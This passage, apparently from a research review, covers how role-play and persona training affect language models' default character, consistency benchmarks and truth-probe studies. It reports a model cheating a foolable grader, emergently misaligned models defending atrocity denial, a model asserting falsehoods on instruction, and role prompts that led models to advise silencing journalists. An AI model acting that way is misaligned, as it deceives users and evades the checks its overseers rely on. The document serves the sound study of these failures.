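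- Loss of return: the model fails to resume its default character when the user ends the scene or tells it to stop.
- Easier displacement by pressure: the model shows its default character when left alone, but it takes fewer or gentler messages to move it away.

A wider range is a skill that most developers would welcome. Deeper identification may be a problem during a scene, for instance if a user in distress needs to know that they are talking to an AI, but it can end completely when the scene does. *Theatre-Neuroscience*, a review of brain research on acting, describes actors who learn to combine their own thoughts and movements with a character's, which "theoretically" compromises their sense of self. That claim is about identification during a performance and leaves open whether any effect lasts afterward. Only leakage, loss of return and easier displacement concern the default character.

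Two models can play a character equally well but differ in whether the character carries over into their other answers. Suppose both play a count who poisons his guests, and someone then asks each of them for a mushroom soup recipe. The first model gives an ordinary recipe. The second gives the same recipe but, still speaking as the count, adds that the guests will never suspect anything.

Both models have the same range, at least for this role, so skill at imitation can't explain the difference. The interpretation of the second model's answer depends on when the user made the request. If the scene was still going on, the joke is good role-play. If the user had ended the scene, the model has failed to return to its own character. If the request opened a new conversation and the model had trained on the count's lines, his voice has leaked into its default character.

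The first model's plain recipe isn't conclusive either. During the scene, that model may have insisted it was human and defended the murders with more conviction than the second model did, then dropped the role all at once. Its own character may also be easy to displace. If the user asks "And what would you really put in it?" and the count reappears, a test that ended with the recipe would have missed that weakness.

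The count's values can matter more than his voice. The second model's soup is safe if it uses button mushrooms. A cheerful recipe that called for death caps would be much worse, because the count's values would have persisted without his voice, and a test that only counted sinister phrases would miss them.

### Practice at keeping characters apart

Role-play training could also have the opposite effect and protect a model's default character. Suppose a model trains on hundreds of characters, including a menacing count and a nurse, each with its own role prompt. Training penalises the model when the count's menace appears in the nurse's lines, and rewards it for using the prompt to tell the characters apart. A model that trains only on the count gets no such correction, so this narrow training could erode its default character by making it sound like him everywhere.

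Phonetic drift in human language learners offers some support. In *A novelty effect in phonetic drift of the native language* (2013), Chang reports that beginners' English drifted surprisingly strongly as they learned Korean, and that the effect was weaker in learners who already knew some Korean. Familiarity with Korean seems to have reduced its influence on their English, though advanced learners drift as well.

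Models differ in how well they keep characters apart. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters in 480 scenes used information that they could not have heard or understood. Characters played by 11 open-weight models often did, although most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. But changing only the layout of the scene or the description of the character raised the error rate in two otherwise reliable open-weight models from under 10 percentage points above the baseline to over 60. Keeping apart what two characters know in one scene is also a different skill from keeping a model's own character separate from those it imitates, and Zhang did not test whether practice improves it.

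Marks and colleagues' school-play comparison supports the contrary hypothesis more directly, because it implies that a clearly labelled role teaches a model only to act. Zhao and colleagues tried such labelling while training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on coding problems, using a grader that the model could fool. When tested with no system prompt, the model cheated in 42% of its answers after training under an ordinary programmer's prompt, and in 23% after training under a prompt that asked for cheating. Labelling the role seems to have helped, but far from reliably, since the second figure varied a lot between runs.

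The contrary hypothesis also has a gap. A model can learn to keep the roles of a count and a nurse separate without learning what to do when there is no role prompt. To learn that, it probably has to practise its default character too. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the model then mentioned them in 39% of answers under other prompts. When they mixed in the original model's answers to requests with no system prompt, the rate under other prompts fell to 4%, while the habit remained under the training prompt. This suggests that the mixture of training data matters as much as the amount of role-play.

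Researchers would have to test a model on roles it never practised to show that it has learned a general skill of keeping characters apart. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), which trains models to keep their safety behaviour the same in any role, has a suitable design. It uses five adversarial roles, such as an edgy hacker who finds rules boring, five benign professional roles and five personality traits. The model trains on four from each group, and the fifth is kept back for testing.

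### What each hypothesis predicts

The clearest test is to train a model on role-play and then examine it with no role prompt. Researchers also need a control, a copy of the model given the same amount of training on harmless data, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe.

| Test with no role prompt | If role-play erodes the default character | If practice keeps characters apart | If further training alone is responsible |
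|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in a new conversation | Habits of the played characters appear, and grow with more training | Those habits stay as rare as before | The style may change, but not towards the played characters |
| Refusals and stated values | They move towards those of the played characters | They stay the same | They change as much in the benign control |
| The same question asked repeatedly | Answers vary more | Answers are as steady as before, or steadier | Answers vary as much in the benign control |
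| First replies after a scene ends | Traces of the role remain | The default character returns at once | The benign control returns just as slowly |
| Pressure to become someone else | Less pressure is enough | It takes as much pressure as before, or more | The benign control gives way just as easily |
| More roles, with the same number of examples | The default character changes more | The default character changes less | The number of roles makes no difference |

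The first two rows work best for a model that has trained on one character or several similar ones. If a model has played a hundred different people, their influences may cancel out on average, since characters as different as a timid clerk and a pirate would push it in opposite directions. Erosion would then appear mainly as more variation between repeated attempts, which a test that reported only averages could miss.

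The choice of roles can also bias the result. If Zhao and colleagues are right, villains are among the characters least likely to affect the assistant's default character, because they differ from it so much. A study that trained only on villains and found no leakage would then be weak evidence for the contrary hypothesis. A fairer test would also include characters close to the assistant, such as a patient tutor who flatters every student.

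## Measuring how far a persona moves a model and how steady it stays

To check predictions like these, researchers have to measure both how far a model's answers change between personas and how much they vary when it gets the same question again under the same persona. The two are easy to confuse. A model that can argue like a bishop and like a burglar might give the same answer every time it plays the bishop, even if its range makes it seem to have no firm character. A model with a much smaller range might give inconsistent answers in every role.

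Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to gauge how much weight people give to harm, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate its 30 scored items in whole numbers from 0 to 5. For half the items, they rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, and for the other half, how much they agree with a moral statement.

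Each model received a role prompt with one of 100 short persona descriptions, followed by a single item, and had to begin its reply with a rating. Costa and colleagues asked one item at a time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They repeated every combination of persona and item 10 times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

### Susceptibility and robustness

Susceptibility (S) measures range. For each question, Costa and colleagues took the model's average rating under each persona and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. S is the mean of these standard deviations over all the questions:

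S = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q τ_q, where τ_q = √[ (1/|P|) · Σ_p (μ_pq − μ̄_q)² ]

Here P is the set of personas, Q is the set of questions, μ_pq is the average rating for persona p on question q, and μ̄_q is the mean of μ_pq over all personas.

Robustness (R) measures steadiness. It starts from σ_pq, the standard deviation of the repeated ratings for one persona on one question, with the usual sample correction of dividing by n − 1. R is the inverse of the average:

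R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ = (1/(|P||Q|)) · Σ_p Σ_q σ_pq

A small example, with invented ratings and only three repetitions, shows how the two come apart.

| Persona | Question | Ratings | Average | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired general | Does disrespect for authority matter? | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Retired general | Does cruelty matter? | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Punk musician | Does disrespect for authority matter? | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
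| Punk musician | Does cruelty matter? | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

On authority, the two averages are 5 and 1. Each is 2 points from their mean of 3, so τ is 2. On cruelty, the two averages are the same, so τ is 0. S is the average of the two τ values, (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The four spreads average 0.25, so R is 1/0.25 = 4.

Suppose a second model gives the same ratings as the first when playing the general, but answers as the musician with 0, 1, 2 on authority and 3, 4, 5 on cruelty. All four averages stay the same, so S is still 1. But the average spread rises to 0.75, so R falls to 1.33.

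S depends on how much the personas differ from one another and doesn't take the model's default answers into account. If every persona raised every rating by two points, S would be zero even though each had moved the model a long way. Measuring that movement requires comparing the answers with those the model gives without a persona, which Costa and colleagues also collected. Averaged over all the models, the purity score was 1.95 with no persona, 4.40 under one persona and 1.02 under another. They picked these two personas because the shifts were large, but a short description of the first was enough to move the score by about half the length of the scale.

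### Fifteen models compared

The benchmark covered 15 models from six families, all dating from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.83 |
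| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

R varies about 33-fold across models, and model family accounts for about 96% of the variation in its logarithm. The two Claude models have by far the highest R, followed by the Gemini and GPT models, while the Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models have the lowest. Larger models are not systematically steadier than smaller ones.

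If nine of ten ratings agree and the tenth is one point off, the spread is 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average spread was 0.009, as if about three in every hundred combinations of persona and question had one such stray rating. DeepSeek V3's was 0.31, as if nearly all of them had one.

S varies much less. The most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible, GPT-4o Mini. The differences between families could be due to chance (p = 0.137).

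Across the 15 models, S and R were almost uncorrelated (r ≈ −0.03, p = 0.91). Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most from persona to persona but was three times as steady as Grok 4, while Llama 4 Scout changed little and was unsteady. So an impressionable model can still be steady. With so few models, the benchmark could have missed a moderate overall correlation, though it would probably have detected a strong one. On the purity questions, there was weak evidence that steadier models changed less (r = −0.49, p = 0.07).

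Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines R and pretraining mainly determines S. The inference about S is plausible, since developers pretrain on much the same kinds of text. The 96% figure is weaker evidence for the inference about R than it appears, because models in a family may also share pretraining data, network design and the software that serves them.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that post-training steadies a model in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions, varying the system prompt and sampling settings. The post-trained models' answers varied about 40% less. This comparison holds pretraining constant, but the models were small and had no assigned personas.

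Costa and colleagues offer a more specific conjecture about why Claude is steady. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them criticise their own answers against a set of principles, which may give them practice in working out how people with different values would respond. Claude would then be steady because it has a clearer idea of each persona, not because it resists playing them. Its middling S fits this, since a model that resisted personas should have a low S. If the conjecture is right, it supports the hypothesis that practice keeps characters apart, but nobody has tested it by training a model with and without the self-criticism.

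### Temperature and missing answers

Another possible explanation is that Claude is simply more certain of its first choice of number. R is very sensitive to this because of temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks something other than the model's most likely token. If the model gives rating n a raw score of z_n, the chance of that rating at temperature T is

p_n(T) = exp(z_n / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

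As T approaches zero, the model gives its most likely rating every time and R goes to infinity. Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, low enough to magnify small differences in certainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models are choosing between 4 and 5. The first model's score for 5 is 1 higher than its score for 4, and the second model's is 0.2 higher. At a temperature of 0.1, their ratings have spreads of 0.007 and 0.32, so the first model's R is about 48 times as high. At a temperature of 1, the spreads are 0.44 and 0.50, so the two models look nearly the same.

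Costa and colleagues found this pattern in five OpenAI models whose probabilities they could read directly. The gaps in R widened as the temperature fell, but the models stayed in the same order. S changed much less. Claude's lead in R may therefore be real but far smaller than 33-fold under other settings.

A smaller problem is that models sometimes refused to rate an item. When a model playing a persona gave no valid rating for an item after several attempts, Costa and colleagues dropped that persona from that model's results. If models tend to refuse when a persona is repugnant, this removes some of the characters furthest from the default and could make a cautious model's S look lower than it is.

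The two measures also work with other questionnaires. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used them to compare models before and after harmful fine-tuning, and found similar changes in GPT-4o with a personality inventory.

### Other tests of a consistent character

S and R both measure a model's behavior in assigned roles, as do most other benchmarks in this area. The other benchmarks usually check whether the model plays the role correctly, but a model that played a shy librarian as a loud braggart every time would still get a high R.

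*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that assigned models 200 personas and asked 10,000 questions set in places that suited the personas, such as a farm for a cowboy. Two judging models scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. The questions covered five tasks: choosing an action, justifying one, speaking in the right manner, staying consistent when questioned about the persona, and responding to provocation without toxic language.

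The scores are hard to read as a measure of character. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), they ranged from 4.51 for GPT-4.5 down to 3.64 for Claude 3 Haiku. But Samuel and colleagues note that Claude 3 Haiku was very resistant to answering as a persona, so its low score may partly reflect a default character that was hard to displace. On the toxicity task, a model playing a hateful character also scores higher for staying civil, which the assistant would do anyway. *Beyond Recall* also objects that a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting what such a person would decide in a new situation.

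Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *InCharacter*, interviewed characters played by models, using open questions instead of having them tick boxes on a personality scale. Another model worked out each character's personality from the answers, and the result was compared with people's ratings of the original character. Across 32 characters, the best set-up matched the human ratings up to 80.7% of the time. Agents from the companion service Character.AI did badly because they tended to give answers that would please the user whatever the character was like, which a box-ticking test could easily miss.

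The format of a test also affects how consistent a model looks. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) gave models the same personas in surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations, and found more consistency in the more structured tasks. A questionnaire that requires a number from 0 to 5 is highly structured, so R probably overstates how steady a persona would be in an open conversation. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores each sentence of free text separately, which can catch a brief lapse that a single score for the whole answer would hide. Sometimes a persona should change, as characters in novels do, and *ArcANE* (2026) tests whether a model is in character for the right point in the story.

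Fewer tests look at the default character. The simplest gives a model a personality inventory with no role prompt, as Han and colleagues did. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) has models rate themselves on 464 traits, then checks whether the ratings fit together as they do for fictional characters. It predicts each self-rating from the other 463, based on how traits go together in human ratings of 2,000 characters, and correlates the predictions with the actual ratings. A model that described itself as both introverted and exuberant would tend to score lower. But the test scores each profile separately, so a model could describe a different believable character each time and still score well.

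Benchmarks that rely on judging models inherit the judges' preferences. Samuel and colleagues averaged two judges' scores and checked the results against human ratings. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three judges, with a fourth model to settle large disagreements. *PsyAgent* (2026) used a single judge throughout its rerun of PersonaGym and repeated the marking with the rubric items in reverse order, but acknowledged that the judge's bias would remain. That judge was a Llama model, as were three of the four models it marked. Using several judges helps only if they have different biases. If they all reward heavy dialect, for instance, their average score will still favor it.

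### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

More seriously, a model may describe itself consistently on a questionnaire and then act differently. Han and colleagues compared the self-descriptions of 12 post-trained models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether they give up a moral judgement when a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between a self-described trait and behaviour in a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce.

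When Han and colleagues used role prompts to tell models to be agreeable, the models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to give in to the user hardly changed (p = 0.67). If moral ratings work the same way, S mostly measures how far a persona changes what a model says about its values, and a model with a high S might act much the same in every role.

The Big Five inventory, which sorts personality into five broad traits, may have been a poor choice, because broad traits only weakly predict particular actions, even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried more specific questions on 11 models. For example, they asked how carefully a model intended to turn over cards in a card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour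 correlated at 0.40 on average across three tasks, about as strongly as in people. Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be fair made more stereotyped choices.

The link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour was much weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For giving in to the user, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the earlier answers had influenced the behaviour just by being in the same conversation. For honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear link overall. Giving the models personas generally made their self-descriptions more stable between conversations, but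 did not restore the link in any model that had lost it.

Questionnaires can help detect that something in a model has changed, but they are weak evidence that the model would refuse a dangerous request or stand by its values under pressure.

### The default character in different settings

Repeating an identical question is also an easy test of steadiness to pass, because in practice the same model writes school essays, news articles and answers on many subjects. *PTCBENCH* (2026) checks whether personality scores shift when the prompt describes different locations or life events, but it uses preset personalities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) assigned no persona and changed only the task. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 100 elephants or receiving a million dollars, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay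 or a video script, or with no stated task.

The broad order of the models' preferences stayed similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the settings where it was highest and lowest. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the task altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices far more often than rewording the question or changing the temperature did.

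Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33% of comparisons, against 12% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. This seems odd given the very high R of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may partly be because a steady model has less noise, which makes differences easier to detect. The shifts themselves were about the same size, since outcomes moved an average of 2.6 places between settings for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.7 for Llama 8B. But Sonnet 4.6's trade-off rates varied the most of any model's, so steadiness can't explain all of its sensitivity.

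These shifts may not be changes in the default character. The model has to speak as the user when it writes a video script, and it may imagine who posts on Reddit when it writes a post there, so the task may bring in a persona that nobody assigned. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

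AI companies test models before releasing them, and these tests focus more on behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A summary of the company's method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes 2,300 sessions in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour and another scores the result on about 30 dimensions, including character. The first model can write the system prompt, play the user and restart the conversation, so the sessions test the default character under many kinds of pressure.

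*Constitutional Adherence* summarises a related test that compares Claude's behaviour with the constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have. The scenarios make Claude choose between what the constitution calls for and what a generic well-behaved model would do. This is useful because a model that lost its character and became a bland assistant could still pass an ordinary safety test.

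Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, also reports repeated interviews about the model's own circumstances. Its self-rated sentiment was highly consistent across interviews, but the concern it raised most often was that its self-reports might not be valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it also followed system prompts that told it to assert something false more often than they did.

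## Playing a character and taking on its beliefs

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists have since abandoned the aether, and the model's training data includes many books explaining why. The model could be performing, or it could be treating the claim as true while it plays the role. A questionnaire can't distinguish the two, because the model would answer it as Darwin too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) therefore examines models' activations as well as their answers.

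The study used 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The mistaken beliefs of 1882 are well documented, whereas nobody can say exactly which facts a fictional character like Voldemort accepts. For each persona, a Claude model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have known to be false. For Darwin, the first set includes the claim that the aether exists, and the second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a model starts to treat only the first set as truer, the persona is the likely cause, because a general tolerance for errors would affect both sets.

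### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. To build one, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing collection and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

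was high for true statements and low for false ones. Here h is the activation. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies.

Raw scores are hard to compare, because they shift with the format of the conversation and differ between models. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

m_F is the average score of statements known to be false, and m_T is the average for true ones. On this scale the average falsehood is at 0 and the average truth at 1. To take invented numbers, if false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a statement with a raw score of −1 is at 0.2. The "lift" is how much a false statement's z rises after training. A lift of 0.05 is a twentieth of the distance from false to true.

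Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model but kept the original probe for prompted personas.

### From Darwin to atrocity denial

In their main experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona through a role prompt, biographical examples in the conversation, fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice, or a form of character training that starts from a written description of the character. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice. This produced emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples. They tested that model on different falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

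They also tested how firmly each model stood by false claims. They wrote a claim as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had a judge model decide whether the model defended the claim. In a second test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Training | Lift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
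|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on a character's answers, the model played the character convincingly. It claimed the character's identity in 98% of answers to questions such as where it was born, and a judge rated its worldview as strongly in character. But the character's false beliefs scored only 0.43 on the truth scale, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both in the character's time and now, and most of that 0.43 was already present before the fine-tuning.

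When challenged on its claim about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin model replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdrew the claim while staying in character. When the emergently misaligned model was challenged on its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities did no harm, it repeated the claim almost word for word.

The model's modern knowledge seems to affect which of a character's opinions it will give up. The personas defended true beliefs 65% of the time and false ones 14% of the time. Darwin's retreat could be good acting, since his role prompt describes him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty alone should also have made the personas back down on true beliefs.

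Role prompts had some effect on the activations. They lowered the scores of nearly all statements, even simple truths, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. But the persona's false beliefs fell only about half as far as the matched falsehoods (0.91 against 1.88 in raw units). Some of this difference may have little to do with the particular persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues put biographical facts in the conversation instead, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 between the two sets of falsehoods, and facts about the other personas produced one of 0.67. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person had this effect.

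The fine-tuned personas, including those from character training, had their role prompts on during these tests. The results therefore show how deeply a model takes on a role while playing it, but not whether Darwin's beliefs would affect the model's answers to an ordinary user. The emergently misaligned model was not asked to play a role, so its lift of 0.28 is the only one of the three in the table that concerns the default character.

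The emergently misaligned model was also trained on more data than the characters, which had 300 answers each. To check whether that explained the difference, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace speaking, with the same settings and number of examples as the bad medical advice. Lovelace's false beliefs rose by 0.17, and the atrocity falsehoods by 0.44. The Lovelace model still defended its claims only 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the misaligned one, so the amount of training is unlikely to be the main cause. But the misaligned model's lift had been 0.28 in the main experiment, so these figures are more useful for ranking methods than for measuring small differences.

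### Why behaviour and probe disagree

Character training made the model defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but with less than half the lift. One likely reason is that arguing back is part of playing a character well. The training rewards answers that stay in character over the model's own out-of-character ones, and a stubborn Machiavelli is more convincing than one who gives in at the first objection. A model can learn to argue back without changing which statements it treats as true.

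Part of the misaligned model's 56% reflects general rigidity, since it defended false claims at high rates on every topic, including a control set of plain factual errors such as Paris being the capital of Germany. Rigidity doesn't explain the whole score, because the model defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%). Models with character training were more selective, defending the persona's own false beliefs 62% of the time and the matched falsehoods 13.5% of the time.

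The two lifts also measure different things. The 0.28 is how far the atrocity falsehoods rose, while the 0.124 is how much further the persona's false beliefs rose than the matched falsehoods. The 0.124 was measured at layer 30, where the original probe could not separate true statements from false ones once they were in chat format. At layer 56, where it could, the figure for character training is 0.201, while ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers had almost no effect.

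Even the 0.201 shift depends on the choice of probe. Character training turned the model's truth direction far from the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between the two. Using the original probe unchanged gives a shift of only 0.04. Keeping that probe's direction but recalculating the points for 0 and 1 on the trained model gives 0.39. All three estimates are positive, so something in the model probably moved towards the character's view of the world, but how far is uncertain.

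Other behaviour suggests the same. After character training, the model denied facts discovered after the persona's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But the role prompt was on, so a model that was only playing Darwin, without taking on his beliefs, would also deny such facts.

### What a truth probe may be tracking

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If the true statements are also more coherent, or more likely to appear in print, the probe may measure one of those properties instead of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledged this, but they ruled out the possibility that the probe was only detecting what the persona would say. They trained another probe to separate claims a persona would endorse from those it would reject. That probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

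A more serious difficulty is that role-play can reverse a truth probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B pre-written conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model's side describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. After this conversation, the probe scored false answers to questions about chakras as more factual than true ones. Its readings on basic science stayed roughly the same.

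Lampinen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training their probe partly on an "opposite day" game, in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose. This was meant to keep the probe from simply tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, but its readings flipped anyway. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The researchers interpret this as role-play and not as a change in what the model knows. That seems right, since a real change of belief would not reverse every time the other side spoke. A large shift on a truth probe therefore does not prove that the model's beliefs have changed.

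This is hard to reconcile with how little role prompts moved the probe towards Darwin's errors. The preceding conversation is a likelier explanation for the difference than whose turn contained the statement. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, so the model read the claim instead of making it, but they report much the same results with the statements in the model's own turn. They tested isolated statements, while Lampinen and colleagues' model had several turns of context on the topic. The readings also changed much less when the model had written a science-fiction story, which is explicitly fictional, than when it had spoken in role.

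*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on answers that three models gave while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters with false beliefs. The paper counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default character. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same role prompt.

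To find out why, they built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct number appeared in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones, so a probe that scored the wrong answer higher was detecting whether the instructions were followed, not whether the answer was true. In others, the false answer was more likely, or matched what the persona privately believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

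They then trained a probe on simple facts and on answers that were either true but broke an instruction or false but followed one. This probe passed all three tests and was the best at separating true from false answers during role-play. This supports the idea that a model playing a flat-earther still has a usable record of what it would say as itself. Earlier probes may have missed that record because of how researchers trained them.

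### When imitation does teach a belief

Training a model on a character's reactions sometimes makes it adopt the belief behind them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on 343 replies written from a single belief about oneself, such as that one is incapable or worthy. During training, a system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

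Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire in which each item had six possible replies, one for each belief in the study. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, even on items about topics the training had not covered, such as how a person explains a failure. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect, so further training alone did not cause the shift.

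Unlike Sturgeon and colleagues, they also tested the models without the role. With no system prompt, or one that said only "You are a helpful assistant", 44% to 88% of the shift remained. The belief also affected performance. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" one. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests.

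These models' new belief did not contradict an established fact. A model's training data contains overwhelming evidence against the aether but little about whether the model itself is capable, so less of it contradicts the new belief. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation. It found that fine-tuning could implant new beliefs, but those that conflicted with basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

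The consistency of the training data probably mattered too. Darwin's 300 answers ranged from smells to whether people can change, whereas the replies Wu and colleagues used all expressed one belief. The effect weakened when they mixed in replies expressing a different belief.

They also found that presenting the same sentences as somebody else's reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but did not eliminate it. The shift was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of a man named Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

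### Four ways to make a model into Voldemort

A model could reject a character's factual claims and still act on the character's values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed Personascope to measure how fully a model takes on an identity and how much its behaviour changes as a result. Personascope has 30 tests, which GPT-4.1 scores using fixed rubrics.

Persona-adoption depth (PAD) combines five measures of identity, including whether the model identifies as the character, whether it admits to playing a part, and whether it keeps up the role when told to drop it and speak as the underlying language model. Value drift (VD) combines six measures of behaviour, including how often the model complies with harmful requests, how misaligned its answers to moral questions are, and whether it claims to know modern programming when playing a character from the past. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

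Personascope counts almost only changes towards harm as value drift, a narrower meaning than the term usually has here. A model playing Marie Curie scored near zero, but it might have adopted values of hers that the tests don't cover.

Berczi and colleagues turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but they behaved very differently.

| Method | PAD | VD | Reply when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists |
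|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested restrictive media laws and national-security charges |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested finding compromising material from their past |
| Role prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested turning the public against them |

The second row shows that a model with a low average can still give a harmful answer. More surprisingly, a two-sentence prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did. That prompt told the model to answer everything in character, and four wordings of the instruction gave similar results. With only "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption was still high at 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. The model evidently acted on Voldemort's values mainly because of the instruction to stay in character.

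The model fine-tuned without tags, however, responds as Voldemort even when it isn't instructed to. A lasting value drift of 0.41 is more serious for the default character than a drift of 0.64 that disappears when the prompt is removed.

Some personas changed the model's name but little else. "Spiral", a mystical persona that users of GPT-4o had encountered, reached an adoption depth of 0.81, but the model playing it refused all 40 harmful requests. Across 58 combinations of model, persona and method, Berczi and colleagues found no case of high value drift with low adoption.

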